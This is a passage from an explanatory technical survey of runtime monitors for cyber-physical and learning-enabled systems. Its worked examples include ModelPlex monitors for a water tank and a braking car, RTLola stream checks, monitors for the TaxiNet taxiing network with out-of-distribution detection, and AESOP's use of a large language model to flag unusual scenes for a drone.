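| Controller monitor | Whether the model allows the proposed command | It rejects an inflow of 0.5 litres per second before the valve opens |
| Prediction monitor | Whether the system stays safe until the next check if it deviates from the model by a limited amount | If the valve may let through 0.05 litres per second too much, it also rejects 0.4, because the level could reach 10.05 litres |
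| Model monitor | Whether the model can explain the change between the last two measurements | It reports a violation if the level rose from 9.6 to 9.9 litres in a second at an inflow of 0.2 |

A simple alarm at 10 litres would be useless, because it would sound when the tank was already overflowing.

To find the conditions for the model monitor, the theorem prover tries to prove that the model can get from the previous measurement to the current one. This is not true of every pair of measurements, so the proof gets stuck. The conditions that remain unproven are the ones to check during operation. For the tank, they are

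−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε

x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺

x ≥ 0, x⁺ ≥ 0, 0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε

where the plus signs mark current values and t⁺ is the time since the last decision. The difficult reasoning takes place in advance, and the computer in the machine only has to put numbers into these formulas. Rounding errors could still make it accept a violation, so Mitsch and Platzer calculate with small intervals that are certain to contain the exact values.

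Mitsch and Platzer point out that an engineer writing the tank's conditions by hand could easily get details wrong, for example by checking only at the end of a cycle that the level is not negative. They also generated monitors for models of cruise control, train control and a ground robot. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended the chain of proofs to the executable program and tested the result on commodity robot hardware.

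### What the theorems guarantee

The model monitor's theorem guarantees that the machine is safe at the latest measurement, but not after it, if the model is provably safe, the machine started in a permitted state, and every pair of consecutive measurements has fitted the model. The controller monitor's theorem adds that an accepted command leaves the machine in a state that the proof covers. The prediction monitor's theorem extends the guarantee until the next check, even if the machine deviates from the model by up to a stated bound.

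The most demanding condition is the bound on how far the real machine may differ from the model between two measurements. Mitsch and Platzer say that no controller can guarantee safety without it. The monitors would still detect deviations when measurements are taken, but the fallback may not keep the machine safe. The checks must also run at least as often as the proof assumes, and the measurements must cover everything that the model changes.

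A later paper, *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018), adds guarantees for the fallback. It distinguishes between wrong commands and wrong physical effects. The system can discard a wrong command before it reaches the motors or brakes, but a wrong physical effect has already happened by the time a sensor measures it. For that case, the paper proves that the system would have stayed safe if the fallback had started when the deviation began, one cycle before the measurement that reveals it.

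### The car on wet ground

The example of the car and the wall shows how much that difference can matter. Suppose the ground is wet, so the car can brake at only 3 m/s² instead of 5. At 10 m/s and 11.41 metres from the wall, the decision module lets the advanced controller accelerate for one last cycle of 0.1 seconds. The backup controller then brakes as hard as it can.

| Moment | Speed | Distance to the wall | Braking distance at 3 m/s² |
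|---|---|---|---|
| Last check before the switch | 10 m/s | 11.41 m | 16.7 m |
| Braking begins | 10.2 m/s | 10.4 m | 17.3 m |
| The model monitor detects the error | 9.9 m/s | 9.4 m | 16.3 m |
| Collision | About 6.5 m/s | 0 | – |

In the first braking cycle, the car loses 0.3 m/s, although the model predicts a loss of 0.5. The model monitor detects the violation at the first measurement, within a tenth of a second. But the car is already braking fully and is about 7 metres short of the distance it needs to stop, so the alarm cannot prevent the collision. Detecting a violated assumption helps only if enough margin remains to respond.

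The prediction monitor would not prevent this collision either. Suppose its designers allow for accelerations up to 2 m/s² above or below the commanded value. The monitor must then allow for the car accelerating at 4 m/s² instead of 2 until the next check, so it would switch at 11.84 metres, 43 centimetres earlier. This covers a deviation that lasts for one cycle, but the monitor's safe set still depends on the brakes delivering 5 m/s² after that.

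A lasting change has to be part of the model. With a braking force of 3 m/s² in the proof, the switching distance becomes

1.01 + 10.2² / (2 × 3) = 18.35 m

The car now stops in time, and the model monitor can treat weak braking as normal. Mitsch and Platzer recommend the same approach for expected sensor errors and disturbances, so that only unexpected deviations trigger a fallback. However, the car also brakes 7 metres earlier on dry roads, where it doesn't need to.

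### Looking for evidence before an emergency

It would be better to detect slippery ground before the car needs its brakes. Gentle braking reveals little, because a car can slow down at 1 m/s² both on dry ground and on ground that allows only 3 m/s². A short test at full braking force would reveal the difference, and the car would still have room to stop if it began the test at least 16.7 metres from the wall and kept braking. But passengers and drivers behind would object to regular tests like this, and the next stretch of road might be more slippery than the one tested.

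Weak acceleration can be an earlier sign of poor grip. In the example, the car reached 10.2 m/s, so its wheels did not spin. If only two wheels drove it and they carried half its weight, the same ground would limit its acceleration to about 1.5 m/s². A command for 2 m/s² would then make these wheels spin, and the car would gain 0.15 m/s in a cycle instead of 0.2. A model monitor could detect this only if the model predicts how strongly the car accelerates. An upper limit on acceleration is enough for the safety proof about the wall, but a monitor derived from that limit would accept the weaker acceleration and miss the sign of poor grip.

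Rain sensors, temperatures near freezing and reports of skidding from vehicles ahead can provide a warning even earlier. They are less reliable, because wet asphalt often still allows hard braking. But a false alarm is less disruptive, because the car can assume 3 m/s² instead of 5, slow down a little, and return to the higher value once it has good evidence of grip. The threshold for these warnings can therefore be more sensitive than the one for an emergency stop.

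### A robot that checked its assumption about obstacles

Margin was also decisive in a simulation study of a delivery robot. *Towards the Verification of Safety-critical Autonomous Systems in Dynamic Environments* (Aniculaesei, Howar and colleagues, 2016) designs the robot on the assumption that moving obstacles never exceed 0.2 m/s, and uses a monitor to check this during operation.

They modelled the robot and the obstacles as timed automata, which are diagrams of states with clocks and rules for moving from one state to another. The robot can be idle, accelerating, driving, braking or stopped. A moving obstacle chooses a new speed at each step, up to a maximum. The robot starts braking when the gap to an oncoming obstacle is no longer greater than

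robot's braking distance + distance the obstacle could cover in that time + buffer

The researchers then used UPPAAL, a tool that searches through the possible behaviours of timed automata, to verify that the robot never collides with an obstacle while moving. This property, called passive safety, does not rule out an obstacle running into a stopped robot.

The proof no longer applies if, for example, an obstacle moves at 0.25 m/s. In the simulation, the monitor checked for such speeds within a certain radius around the robot, and the robot braked to a stop when the monitor detected one. Aniculaesei and colleagues varied this radius and the obstacles' maximum speed, counted collisions, and found that the robot remained safe in "a larger subset" of environments than its original assumption covered. They present this result as a map of test results rather than a percentage. The robot still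 collided with obstacles that kept to 0.2 m/s if the radius was too small, and with obstacles that were too fast even if the radius was large.

The study covers only one obstacle approaching head-on in a single lane. The reported tests vary the speed and the radius but do not compare runs with and without the monitor, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from the monitor and how much from the buffer. The researchers also translated their automata into Python by hand, which can introduce errors that the proof does not cover. *From Timed Automata to Go* addresses this problem by combining formally verified code generation from such automata with run-time monitoring, particularly for systems that also contain older, unverified software.

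### Noisy and incomplete measurements

The tank's formula x⁺ = x + f⁺t⁺ requires an exact match, which real sensors never provide. Mitsch and Platzer (2018) therefore use a weaker condition, under which the monitor accepts two readings if some pair of true values, each within the sensor's known error of its reading, would fit the model. The controller must then choose commands that are safe for every true value compatible with the reading.

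A monitor that compares only two consecutive readings at a time can miss a violated assumption. Suppose it tracks another aircraft that the model assumes to be flying at a constant speed, using a sensor accurate to within 10 m/s. Two readings may then differ by up to 20 m/s. If the sensor reports 50, 58, 66 and 74 m/s, every step is within this limit, but no constant speed fits all four readings because the first and last differ by 24 m/s. The total permitted drift after n steps is 2Δ(n + 1), where Δ is the maximum sensor error, so after ten steps it is 220 m/s.

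Mitsch and Platzer close this gap by carrying the range of possible true values forward from one reading to the next. The reading of 50 allows speeds from 40 to 60 m/s. The next reading narrows the range to 48–60, and the third narrows it to 56–60. The fourth allows only 64–84, which does not overlap that range, so the monitor raises an alarm. The monitor needs to store only the two ends of the range. It cannot distinguish a drifting sensor from an accelerating aircraft using this signal alone.

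The monitors were tested with random sensor errors in simulations of 50 cycles, repeated 100 times. For a train, every step the monitor accepted fit the model, and about 2% of the harmless steps triggered false alarms. For a water tank, about 6% of the accepted steps deviated from the model, and about 7% of the harmless steps triggered false alarms. Such undetected deviations are not necessarily dangerous, because the controller keeps a safety margin for sensor errors.

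The proof assumes that sensor errors never exceed the stated limit. The two failed accelerometers on the Boeing 777 near Perth would have violated this assumption. A monitor that checks how readings change can also miss some faults. If a car's distance sensor always reads half a metre too long, the measured distance still shrinks at the rate the model predicts, so the readings match the model. Detecting the error requires an independent measurement of the same distance.

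An inaccurate model causes the opposite problem. The equations for Jäger and colleagues' wheeled robot left out wheel slip and motor delays, so a strict model monitor would probably have raised alarms on many ordinary drives. Mitsch and Platzer (2016) advise developers to revise a model that is often violated. Widening the tolerance would also stop the alarms, but the machine would need larger safety margins.

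### Timed conditions on live data

Many machines are too complex for a complete safety proof. In *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, a doctoral thesis on drones and similar machines, Schirmer (2025) notes that formal verification scales poorly when continuous motion is involved and that testing covers only the scenarios its designers select. In Schirmer's approach, engineers instead write individual conditions in a formal language, and software generates a monitor from them. This requires no model of the whole machine, but a passed check guarantees only that the condition itself holds.

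RTLola, one of these languages, treats sensor data as streams of values that arrive over time. Schwenger (2020), in *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes a check that a barometer delivers between 9 and 11 readings per second. In RTLola, it can be written like this:

```
input pressure: Float32
output readings_per_sec @ 1Hz :=
    pressure.aggregate(over: 1s, using: count)
trigger readings_per_sec < 9 "Readings too rare"
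trigger readings_per_sec > 11 "Readings too frequent"
```

The first line declares the incoming stream of pressure readings. The next statement creates a stream that counts, once a second, the readings from the past second. The two triggers raise an alarm if the count is too low or too high. Because the count runs on a clock, the monitor also detects when the barometer stops sending data.

This check does not cover every one-second period. Suppose the barometer sends three readings in the first half of one second and seven in the second half, then seven in the first half of the next second and three in the second half. The monitor counts ten readings in each second, but the barometer sends fourteen between the middle of the first second and the middle of the next.

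Schwenger accepts such gaps to limit memory use. A rule such as "every request must be granted within one second" requires the monitor to store the time of each open request, and any number may arrive. Some temporal logics, formal languages for statements about time, can express the rule exactly, but their monitors may run out of memory. RTLola permits only conditions whose memory use engineers can calculate in advance, so developers sometimes have to use a less precise check.

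In a flight example, Schwenger's monitor checks whether an aircraft takes detours between waypoints. It adds up the distance flown since the last waypoint and compares this with the straight-line distance when the aircraft reaches the next one. With a tolerance of 200 metres, the monitor issues a warning if the aircraft has flown 2.3 kilometres between waypoints that are 2 kilometres apart. After more than ten such deviations, it reports an error. The comparison takes place only on arrival, so an aircraft that gets lost and never reaches the next waypoint triggers no warning. Detecting that case would require a second check that runs at regular intervals.

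Comparing two sensors raises a similar timing problem, since their readings may not arrive together. The monitor can wait until both deliver a value at the same moment or use the last known value of the slower one. If an aircraft is accelerating at 5 m/s² and one speed reading is half a second old, the readings will differ by 2.5 m/s even if both sensors are perfect. RTLola makes developers specify how to handle old values. Schwenger's example also raises an alarm only after three excessive differences in a row, which filters out brief errors but delays the alarm by two readings.

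Schirmer reports that monitors for drone operations and machine-learning components proved effective in flight tests. Their applications include geofencing and checking the flight path. A monitor that runs on the drone's own computer has direct access to internal data and shares the same clock, but a computer failure can disable both the monitor and the system it checks. A monitor on a separate device is better protected from such failures, but it receives less information and is harder to synchronise.

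### Conditions that cannot be decided in time

Some conditions remain undecided even with perfect data. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Abate, Feron and Coogan, 2019) therefore uses monitors with three verdicts. The verdict is "true" if no future course of events could violate the condition, "false" if none could satisfy it, and "inconclusive" otherwise. The condition "the robot never touches the wall" can become false but never true while the robot is operating. "The robot eventually reaches the charging station" can become true, but without a deadline it never becomes false, no matter how long the robot has been stuck.

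Adding a deadline makes the second condition decidable, although a simple monitor may have to wait until the deadline passes. The first condition is more dangerous, because the logic contains no information about braking. The verdict on "never touches the wall" is inconclusive until the impact, even if the car is already too close to the wall to stop.

Abate and colleagues therefore combine the monitor with a model of the machine's motion and a backup controller. At each step, the main controller must propose a series of commands that leads back to a region where the backup can keep the machine safe indefinitely. The system simulates these commands and checks the predicted path with the monitor. If the path is acceptable, the system carries out the first command and stores the rest. If the main controller cannot propose an acceptable series at the next step, the system follows the stored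 commands back to the safe region, where the backup takes over permanently.

This lets the main controller leave the backup's region temporarily, as long as it has already shown that it can return. The method works only for conditions whose violation becomes definite after a finite time, which excludes the charging-station rule if it has no deadline. Like Simplex, it depends on an accurate model of the machine.

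Developers can settle some of the remaining questions after a flight. Schirmer distinguishes monitoring during operation from the analysis of complete log files, which software can search forwards and backwards without a time limit. One of his methods divides a log into segments and matches them with parts of the specification to show which parts the machine violated. Another finds the smallest changes to a recorded run that would have made it meet the specification. He applied both to a drone landing on a ship. The results can help developers correct the software before the next flight.

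## Monitoring a neural network that steers an aircraft on the ground

The monitors for the water tank and the barometer check quantities that engineers can name, such as the water level or the number of readings. A neural network that processes camera images is harder to monitor because nobody knows exactly which properties of an image determine its output. Many researchers have studied this problem using TaxiNet, a Boeing research system that keeps a taxiing aircraft on the centreline.

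Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, describe a version with 24 layers. It takes a picture of the taxiway and returns two numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centreline in metres, called the cross-track error, and the angle between its nose and the line, called the heading error. A conventional controller converts these numbers into a steering command. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026), which uses a smaller network called TinyTaxiNet, gives the rule as

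steering angle = −0.74 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂

where p̂ is the estimated offset and θ̂ the estimated heading error. The minus signs steer the aircraft back towards the line. The rule contains nothing that could reveal a wrong estimate. If the network always places the aircraft 3 metres too far to the right, the controller steers until the estimate is zero, and the aircraft then rolls along 3 metres to the left of the line.

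Păsăreanu and colleagues' industry partner set two safety limits. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline, and its heading error must not exceed 35 degrees.

### Conditions that nobody thought to list

*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) describes flight simulator tests of a similar system. The network used images from a camera on the right wing and had been trained only on images taken at 9 a.m. It worked well in the morning and even better around noon, but its success rate dropped sharply after 2 p.m. In the afternoon the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway in front of the camera, and the training images contained no such shadow.

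He and Schumann also covered parts of the image with a black patch to imitate dirt on the lens. The effect depended heavily on where the patch was. One network performed very well overall but failed when the patch was in certain places. A second network was worse overall but less sensitive to the patch.

They turned such findings into 28 conditions for a run-time monitor. For example, the system may operate only between 9 a.m. and 2.30 p.m. The network's outputs must not freeze or jump around, and the aircraft must not spend more than 10 seconds on the right side of the runway while pointing further right. When dirt appears in one of the critical places, the monitor switches to the second network. The monitor tolerates short violations to avoid too many false alarms.

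The time limit shows how indirect such conditions are. On an overcast afternoon there is no shadow, so the rule needlessly prevents taxiing. On a runway that points in another direction, the shadow may fall in front of the camera in the morning, when the rule allows taxiing. He and Schumann found the problem by varying the time of day in the simulator, where each run took about three minutes. Such a search covers only the conditions that the simulator can vary.

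A more basic reason a complete list is unlikely is that developers often use machine learning because they cannot specify the task in full, as *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) points out. Aviation's software rules also require evidence that a program does what its requirements state and nothing else. Engineers normally trace each piece of code to a requirement, but a network's behaviour comes from millions of learned numbers, none of which corresponds to a requirement.

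### The Collins architecture

Collins Aerospace, a manufacturer of aircraft electronics, responded by surrounding the network with conventional monitors. It did this work with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota in Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. According to Collins Aerospace, the demonstration used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes four monitors:

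| Monitor | What it does | When the system uses it |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | Adds up the GPS velocity signal to estimate the offset | Normally |
| Computer vision | Finds the centreline with conventional edge and pattern detection | If GPS is missing or less accurate |
| Inertial | Adds up measured accelerations, starting from the last good estimate | If both of the others are missing |
| Confidence | Checks whether the camera image resembles the training data | To decide whether the aircraft can resume after slowing or halting |

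The inertial monitor is the last resort because its errors grow quickly. A constant error of 0.05 m/s² in the sideways acceleration produces a position error of 2.5 metres after 10 seconds.

A selector continually chooses the position monitor with the highest confidence. A contingency manager then commands normal speed, slow or halt. The Collins team generated both components from formal specifications, together with a proof that they are correct, but as in Simplex, the proof does not cover the network.

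The contingency manager considers where the aircraft would stop as well as where it is. Suppose an aircraft taxis at 5 m/s, points 10 degrees to the right of the centreline and can brake at 1 m/s². It needs 12.5 metres to stop and moves 2.2 metres further to the right in that distance. If it is already 6 metres to the right of the line, it will stop 8.2 metres from it, beyond the limit. At half the speed it would stop at 6.5 metres. Slowing down early therefore reduces the number of halts and gives the network time to improve its estimate. A stationary aircraft on a runway is also a hazard, and avoiding unnecessary stops was one of the team's stated aims.

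To provoke failures, the team trained networks badly. One learned only from morning images and steered at 4 p.m., first without the monitors and then with them. Another learned only from afternoon images and steered at noon, and the system slowed or stopped the aircraft based on its predicted offset. Cofer reports that the monitors intervened to maintain safety in both cases. He does not give the number of runs, runway excursions or needless stops. The demonstration shows that the architecture can catch this type of failure, but not how reliably it does so or how often it stops an aircraft that is in no danger.

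The monitors are also less independent than they appear in the table. The vision monitor and the network both need a usable camera image, so dirt on the lens can affect both. The system also uses the vision estimate to correct the GPS position, and the inertial monitor starts from either the vision or the GPS estimate. If the vision monitor mistakes the edge of a shadow for the centreline, the error can spread to all three monitors. Cofer asks whether engineers can build monitors and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. This seems feasible for taxiing, because GPS measures the same offset in a different way. Many other tasks that vision networks perform, such as recognising a pedestrian, have no such alternative.

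### Measuring how unusual an image is

The confidence monitor deals with the general problem of detecting inputs unlike the data a learned component was trained on, called out-of-distribution detection. Koutsoukos's *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* develops one method, conformal anomaly detection, for streams of sensor data.

It uses a second neural network, an autoencoder, which compresses an image and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder has practised on the training images, so it reconstructs similar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. The reconstruction error is a measure of strangeness, but the number means little until there is something to compare it with. The developers therefore set aside some ordinary images as a calibration set and compute

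p = share of calibration images with at least as large an error

Suppose there are 20 calibration images and a new image has a reconstruction error of 9. If 12 of the calibration images have an error of 9 or more, p is 0.6 and the new image is ordinary. If only one does, p is 0.05 and the new image is unusual.

An alarm at every p of 0.05 or less would be a nuisance, since by construction about 5% of ordinary images fall below that value. With ten images a second, this means a false alarm every two seconds. Koutsoukos therefore combines several p-values into one number, called a martingale:

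M = ∫₀¹ ∏ₖ ε pₖ^(ε−1) dε

The product becomes large when many p-values are small, and the integral averages over the parameter ε so that nobody has to choose it. Three p-values of 0.5 give M = 0.4, three of 0.05 give 7.2, and five of 0.05 give 34. The detector then keeps a running total:

new total = max(0, old total + M − δ)

With δ = 2 and an alarm threshold of 10, an image with M = 7.2 adds 5.2 to the total, and a second one triggers the alarm. Ordinary images with M = 0.4 keep the total at zero.

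Successive camera images look alike, so their p-values are not independent. If the detector multiplied them over a whole journey, M would rise even when the journey was ordinary. In one version, Koutsoukos avoids this by having the autoencoder produce several slightly different reconstructions of the same image, each with its own p-value. Another version uses only a short window of recent images.

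In a test on Boeing's airport images, the networks had been trained on aircraft and ground vehicles, and people served as the unknown class. The test contained 3,249 images of known classes and 1,135 of people. The detector's area under the curve was about 0.85, meaning that it scored a randomly chosen image of a person as more unusual than a randomly chosen image of a known class about 85% of the time. That is well above the 50% expected from guessing, but a threshold that catches nearly all the people would also flag many aircraft and vehicles.

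### Unusual images and wrong answers

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) raise a more fundamental objection in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They argue that a monitor should reject wrong answers rather than unusual inputs. A detector of unusual inputs may interrupt the service unnecessarily by rejecting an unfamiliar image that the network handles correctly, and it misses the network's mistakes on familiar images.

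They add that "unusual" has no clear boundary. When they brightened small photographs of animals and vehicles in steps, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and then 38%. Deciding which step takes the images out of the training distribution is subjective, but anyone with the right labels can count the errors.

Their accuracy figures can be used to calculate how a perfect detector of brightened images would perform on 10,000 original photographs and 10,000 at the third brightness level. It would reject every brightened image, which would stop 4,480 wrong answers but also discard 5,520 correct ones, more than half of everything it rejected. It would accept every original, so 630 errors on those images would get through.

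Guérin and colleagues tested such a perfect detector in 54 scenarios, using the known origin of each image. The scenarios paired two types of network with 27 sets of unusual images, which contained new kinds of objects, altered pictures or deliberate attacks. Even with new objects, where the network cannot be right, the detector missed more than 7% of all errors in most cases. It missed a larger share with altered pictures and attacks. Six real monitors also ranked differently when scored on detecting unusual inputs than when scored on detecting wrong answers. A developer who chooses a monitor by its published score for unusual inputs may therefore miss the one that best detects wrong answers.

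The objection concerns the goal and the scoring more than the technique, since most existing detectors can serve either purpose. Developers usually fit a monitor to all the training images, including those the network gets wrong. Guérin and colleagues also found that leaving these out raised the average share of detected errors from 75% to 77%, with almost no additional false alarms. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, a 2024 study of how to set monitor thresholds, also judges a monitor by whether it rejects wrong answers and accepts right ones.

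### A test on runway images

Dario and colleagues offer a partial defence of input monitors. Three of the five researchers also wrote the objection, so this is more a refinement than an independent reply. They keep the distinction but argue that different monitors address different threats, and they tested three of them on a network that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing:

- The first monitor checks the operational design domain, here whether the aircraft's position and attitude are within the permitted approach.
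- The second checks whether the image is unusual, using its brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure of visual variety) and number of edges.
- The third checks whether values inside the network lie within the range seen during correct detections.

The network was wrong about 20% of the time on 2,212 simulated images of 79 unfamiliar runways. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other columns.

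| Monitor | Wrong answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Share of rejections that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | – |
| Design domain | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 22% |
| Unusual image | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 21% |
| Inside the network | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 38% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 24% |

Dario and colleagues emphasise that the three monitors catch different errors and together stop about half of them. But if a monitor rejected images at random, 20% of its rejections would be correct, and the first two monitors do barely better. Together, the three monitors reject about 41% of the images, and the network is still wrong on 18% of the rest. These results support the objection, at least for ordinary images.

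With the strongest noise added to the images, the network was wrong on 82% of them. The monitor for unusual images caught all of these errors, while the one inside the network caught fewer than 6%, because the noise disturbed the values it relies on. This is the best argument for checking the input separately. However, the same input monitor also rejected almost every image with mild noise, although the network was right on 68% of them, and it missed most of the errors caused by moderate frost-like blurring.

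An aircraft that receives many images a second can skip a few of them, but not all the images on a foggy approach. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors still reject too many correct answers to be used in safety-critical systems.

### Errors that the aircraft can tolerate

Even a wrong answer need not be dangerous. If the aircraft is 5 metres to the right of the line and the network estimates 4, the controller still steers left. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore ask which outputs would actually lead the aircraft off the taxiway. They calculate the weakest assumption about the network, which permits every sequence of outputs that is certain to keep the aircraft safe and forbids all others. The procedure does not examine the network at all:

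1. Model the controller and the aircraft as a finite set of states, and let the network's estimates take any value, however wrong.
2. Mark the states in which the aircraft has left the taxiway or turned too far.
3. Work backwards and mark every state from which no later estimate can prevent this.
4. Forbid every sequence of estimates that could lead to a marked state.

In the simplest model, the taxiway has three strips (left, centre and right), and the aircraft points left, straight ahead or right. It starts in the centre, pointing straight ahead. If an estimate makes the controller turn right, the aircraft moves into the right-hand strip and points right. The monitor then accepts only estimates that make the controller turn left, and any other estimate stops the system.

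Three estimates are acceptable at this point: that the aircraft is in the centre strip pointing right, in the right-hand strip pointing straight ahead, or in the right-hand strip pointing right. Only one is correct, but all three lead to a left turn. Accepting any of them is more permissive than requiring the correct estimate, and Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest using such tolerances in training and testing too.

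The monitor does this without measuring where the aircraft is. Its seven states correspond to the seven combinations of strip and direction that the modelled aircraft can reach, so in effect it calculates the position from a known start and the steering commands given since. With 101 strips instead of three, the monitor has 301 states and takes 82 seconds to generate. If the nosewheel slips on a wet taxiway, the monitor's state no longer matches the aircraft's actual position.

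The monitor can also stop the aircraft too often. To estimate how often, Păsăreanu and colleagues measured the network's errors on 11,108 images. In their figures, it recognised the centre strip 96% of the time but the right-hand strip only 60% of the time, so it was least reliable where mistakes matter most. They then calculated the probability that the outputs would violate the assumption at some point during a run. This probability approached 100% with longer runs, though more slowly for a more accurate network.

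This is expected of any small risk that recurs. If the chance of a violation were 1% per step, the chance of at least one violation would reach 63% after 100 steps. The calculation also treats errors as independent, while a real shadow can cause errors in many consecutive images. A monitor of this type may guarantee safety in the model and still be impractical on a long taxi route, unless stopping causes little disruption or another sensor supplies the true position, which allows a less strict assumption.

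### Combining confidence in several assumptions

The methods so far produce separate alarms. In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues propose combining them into a single measure of confidence that the assumptions of the safety proof still hold. Their example is an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. Its proof assumes, among other things, that the vehicle responds to commands as modelled, that its distance estimates are accurate enough, and that the obstacle detector neither misses obstacles nor reports ones that aren't there.

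The designers first work out which assumptions matter in each situation. If the detector reports no obstacle, it cannot have given a false alarm, but it may have missed an obstacle, which would be serious. If it reports one, the assumptions that matter are instead that the obstacle is real and that its estimated distance is accurate. (The paper's formula swaps these two cases, apparently by mistake.) Leaving out irrelevant assumptions keeps the overall figure from being needlessly low.

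Each monitor then outputs a probability that its assumption holds. The vehicle may still be safe when an assumption fails, so the combined confidence is a lower bound on the probability of safety. The accuracy of this bound depends on the individual probabilities, so predictions that a neural network makes with 90% confidence must be correct about 90% of the time.

It would be tempting to multiply the figures, but this is correct only if the assumptions fail independently. Ruchkin and colleagues point out that assumptions about the same component are almost always related, because murky water can blur a sonar image and cause a missed obstacle and a wrong distance at once. Suppose two assumptions each hold with a probability of 90%:

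| How the failures are related | Both assumptions hold | At least one holds |
|---|---|---|
| They always occur together | 90% | 90% |
| They are independent | 81% | 99% |
| They never occur together | 80% | 100% |

If the proof needs both assumptions, multiplying their probabilities gives 81%, which is too pessimistic when they fail together. For a backup, assuming independent failures is too optimistic. If the Collins system had two position monitors that were each right 90% of the time but depended on the same dirty camera, the chance that at least one was right could be only 90%, not the 99% expected from independent monitors. The risk of losing both would then be ten times higher than expected.

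Ruchkin and colleagues propose building one joint model for all the assumptions about a component and learning the relationships between components from training data and simulations, but they report no experimental results. Relationships learned in clear water also may not hold in murky water, where the combined figure is needed most.

### Steering with an uncertain estimate

Several newer methods let the aircraft continue with a command that is safe despite the uncertainty. Mitsch and Platzer did this for sensors with a known maximum error, but a neural network has no such known limit. Conformal methods can offer a statistical substitute. They turn one estimate into a set of possible positions that contains the true one in, say, 95% of cases. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) applies this to a simulated taxiing task in which a network assigns each image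 to one of 15 combinations of offset and heading. The percentage holds only while new images resemble those used for calibration, so sets calibrated on morning images may be too small in the afternoon.

Deliberate attacks are harder to handle because an attacker can look for the changes that do the most damage. *GUARDIAN* (2026) presents a safety filter against such attacks and tests it on a simulated aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s. Without the filter, small calculated changes to the observations steered the aircraft beyond its safety limits. The filter combines mathematical bounds on the network's output with an analysis of the states the aircraft can reach, so it needs a limit on how much the attacker can change the observations. A large shadow may exceed that limit even when there is no attacker.

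Another approach, from *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026), aims to make rules about images easier to write by stating them in terms of embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent images. A monitor can then check a rule such as "the gripper does not drop the object before reaching the deposit box" without a separate program to measure the positions of the gripper and the object, but a person still has to think of the rule.

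## Language models as monitors for situations nobody listed

Rules are hardest to think of when the danger depends on what a scene means. A driverless car that can recognise stop signs and billboards may still brake on an open road because a billboard shows a stop sign. A lorry carrying switched-off traffic lights can also mislead it. In both scenes every object is familiar and every sensor works, so a range check finds no fault. Engineers call such cases semantic anomalies, and there are far too many possible combinations of objects to list.

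People usually spot the problem at once from general knowledge. Large language models have learned much of that knowledge from text, and Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) use one as a run-time monitor in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*. But a query to GPT-4 from the small computer they chose for their drone took 19 seconds on average. Their system, AESOP, therefore checks every scene with a fast method and consults the language model only about unusual ones.

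### A fast check and a slow one

One cycle runs like this:

1. An object detector turns the camera image into a short text, such as "drone on the red box".
2. A small language model converts the text into an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists of numbers.
3. The monitor compares this embedding with stored embeddings from normal operation.
4. If nothing similar is on record, the system sends the text to a large language model. The model decides whether the anomaly matters and, if so, which of several prepared fallbacks fits.
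5. Until the answer arrives, the planner keeps those fallbacks within reach.

In its simplest form, the comparison in step 3 is

similarity = largest value of (e · eᵢ) / (|e| |eᵢ|)

where e is the new embedding and eᵢ runs through the stored ones. The result is 1 if the new list points in exactly the same direction as a stored one. Sinha and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that 95% of normal descriptions pass. If that threshold were 0.90, a single flying bird with a similarity of 0.94 would pass, and a swarming flock with 0.86 would trigger the slow stage.

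About 5% of normal scenes also trigger it, but these false alarms usually slow the flight for only a few seconds because the language model can dismiss them.

### Keeping the landing sites within reach

A drone is flying at its top speed of 5 m/s when the fast stage raises an alarm. The language model needs 4 seconds to answer, and the drone has to reach a landing site within 10 seconds of the alarm. There is a field 20 metres behind it, a car park 5 metres ahead and a flat roof 35 metres ahead. Leaving out acceleration and descent, this is what happens if the drone simply flies on:

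| Time since the alarm | Position | Distance it can still fly | Sites within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 50 m | Field, car park, roof |
| 3 s | 15 m | 35 m | Field (only just), car park, roof |
| 4 s | 20 m | 30 m | Car park, roof |
| 6 s | 30 m | 20 m | Roof |

If the language model takes 4 seconds to choose the field, the drone is by then 40 metres away from it and can fly only 30. If the drone hovered while waiting, the roof would be out of reach. To keep all three sites within reach, the drone must be between 5 and 10 metres ahead of its starting point when the answer arrives, which means slowing to an average of 1.25 to 2.5 m/s. With a delay of 5 seconds, no position would keep all three within reach, and the planner would have to drop one from the list before querying the language model.

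AESOP finds such a motion by planning a separate path to each fallback and requiring all the paths to start with the same commands:

u¹ₖ = u²ₖ = … = uᵈₖ for every step k from 0 to K

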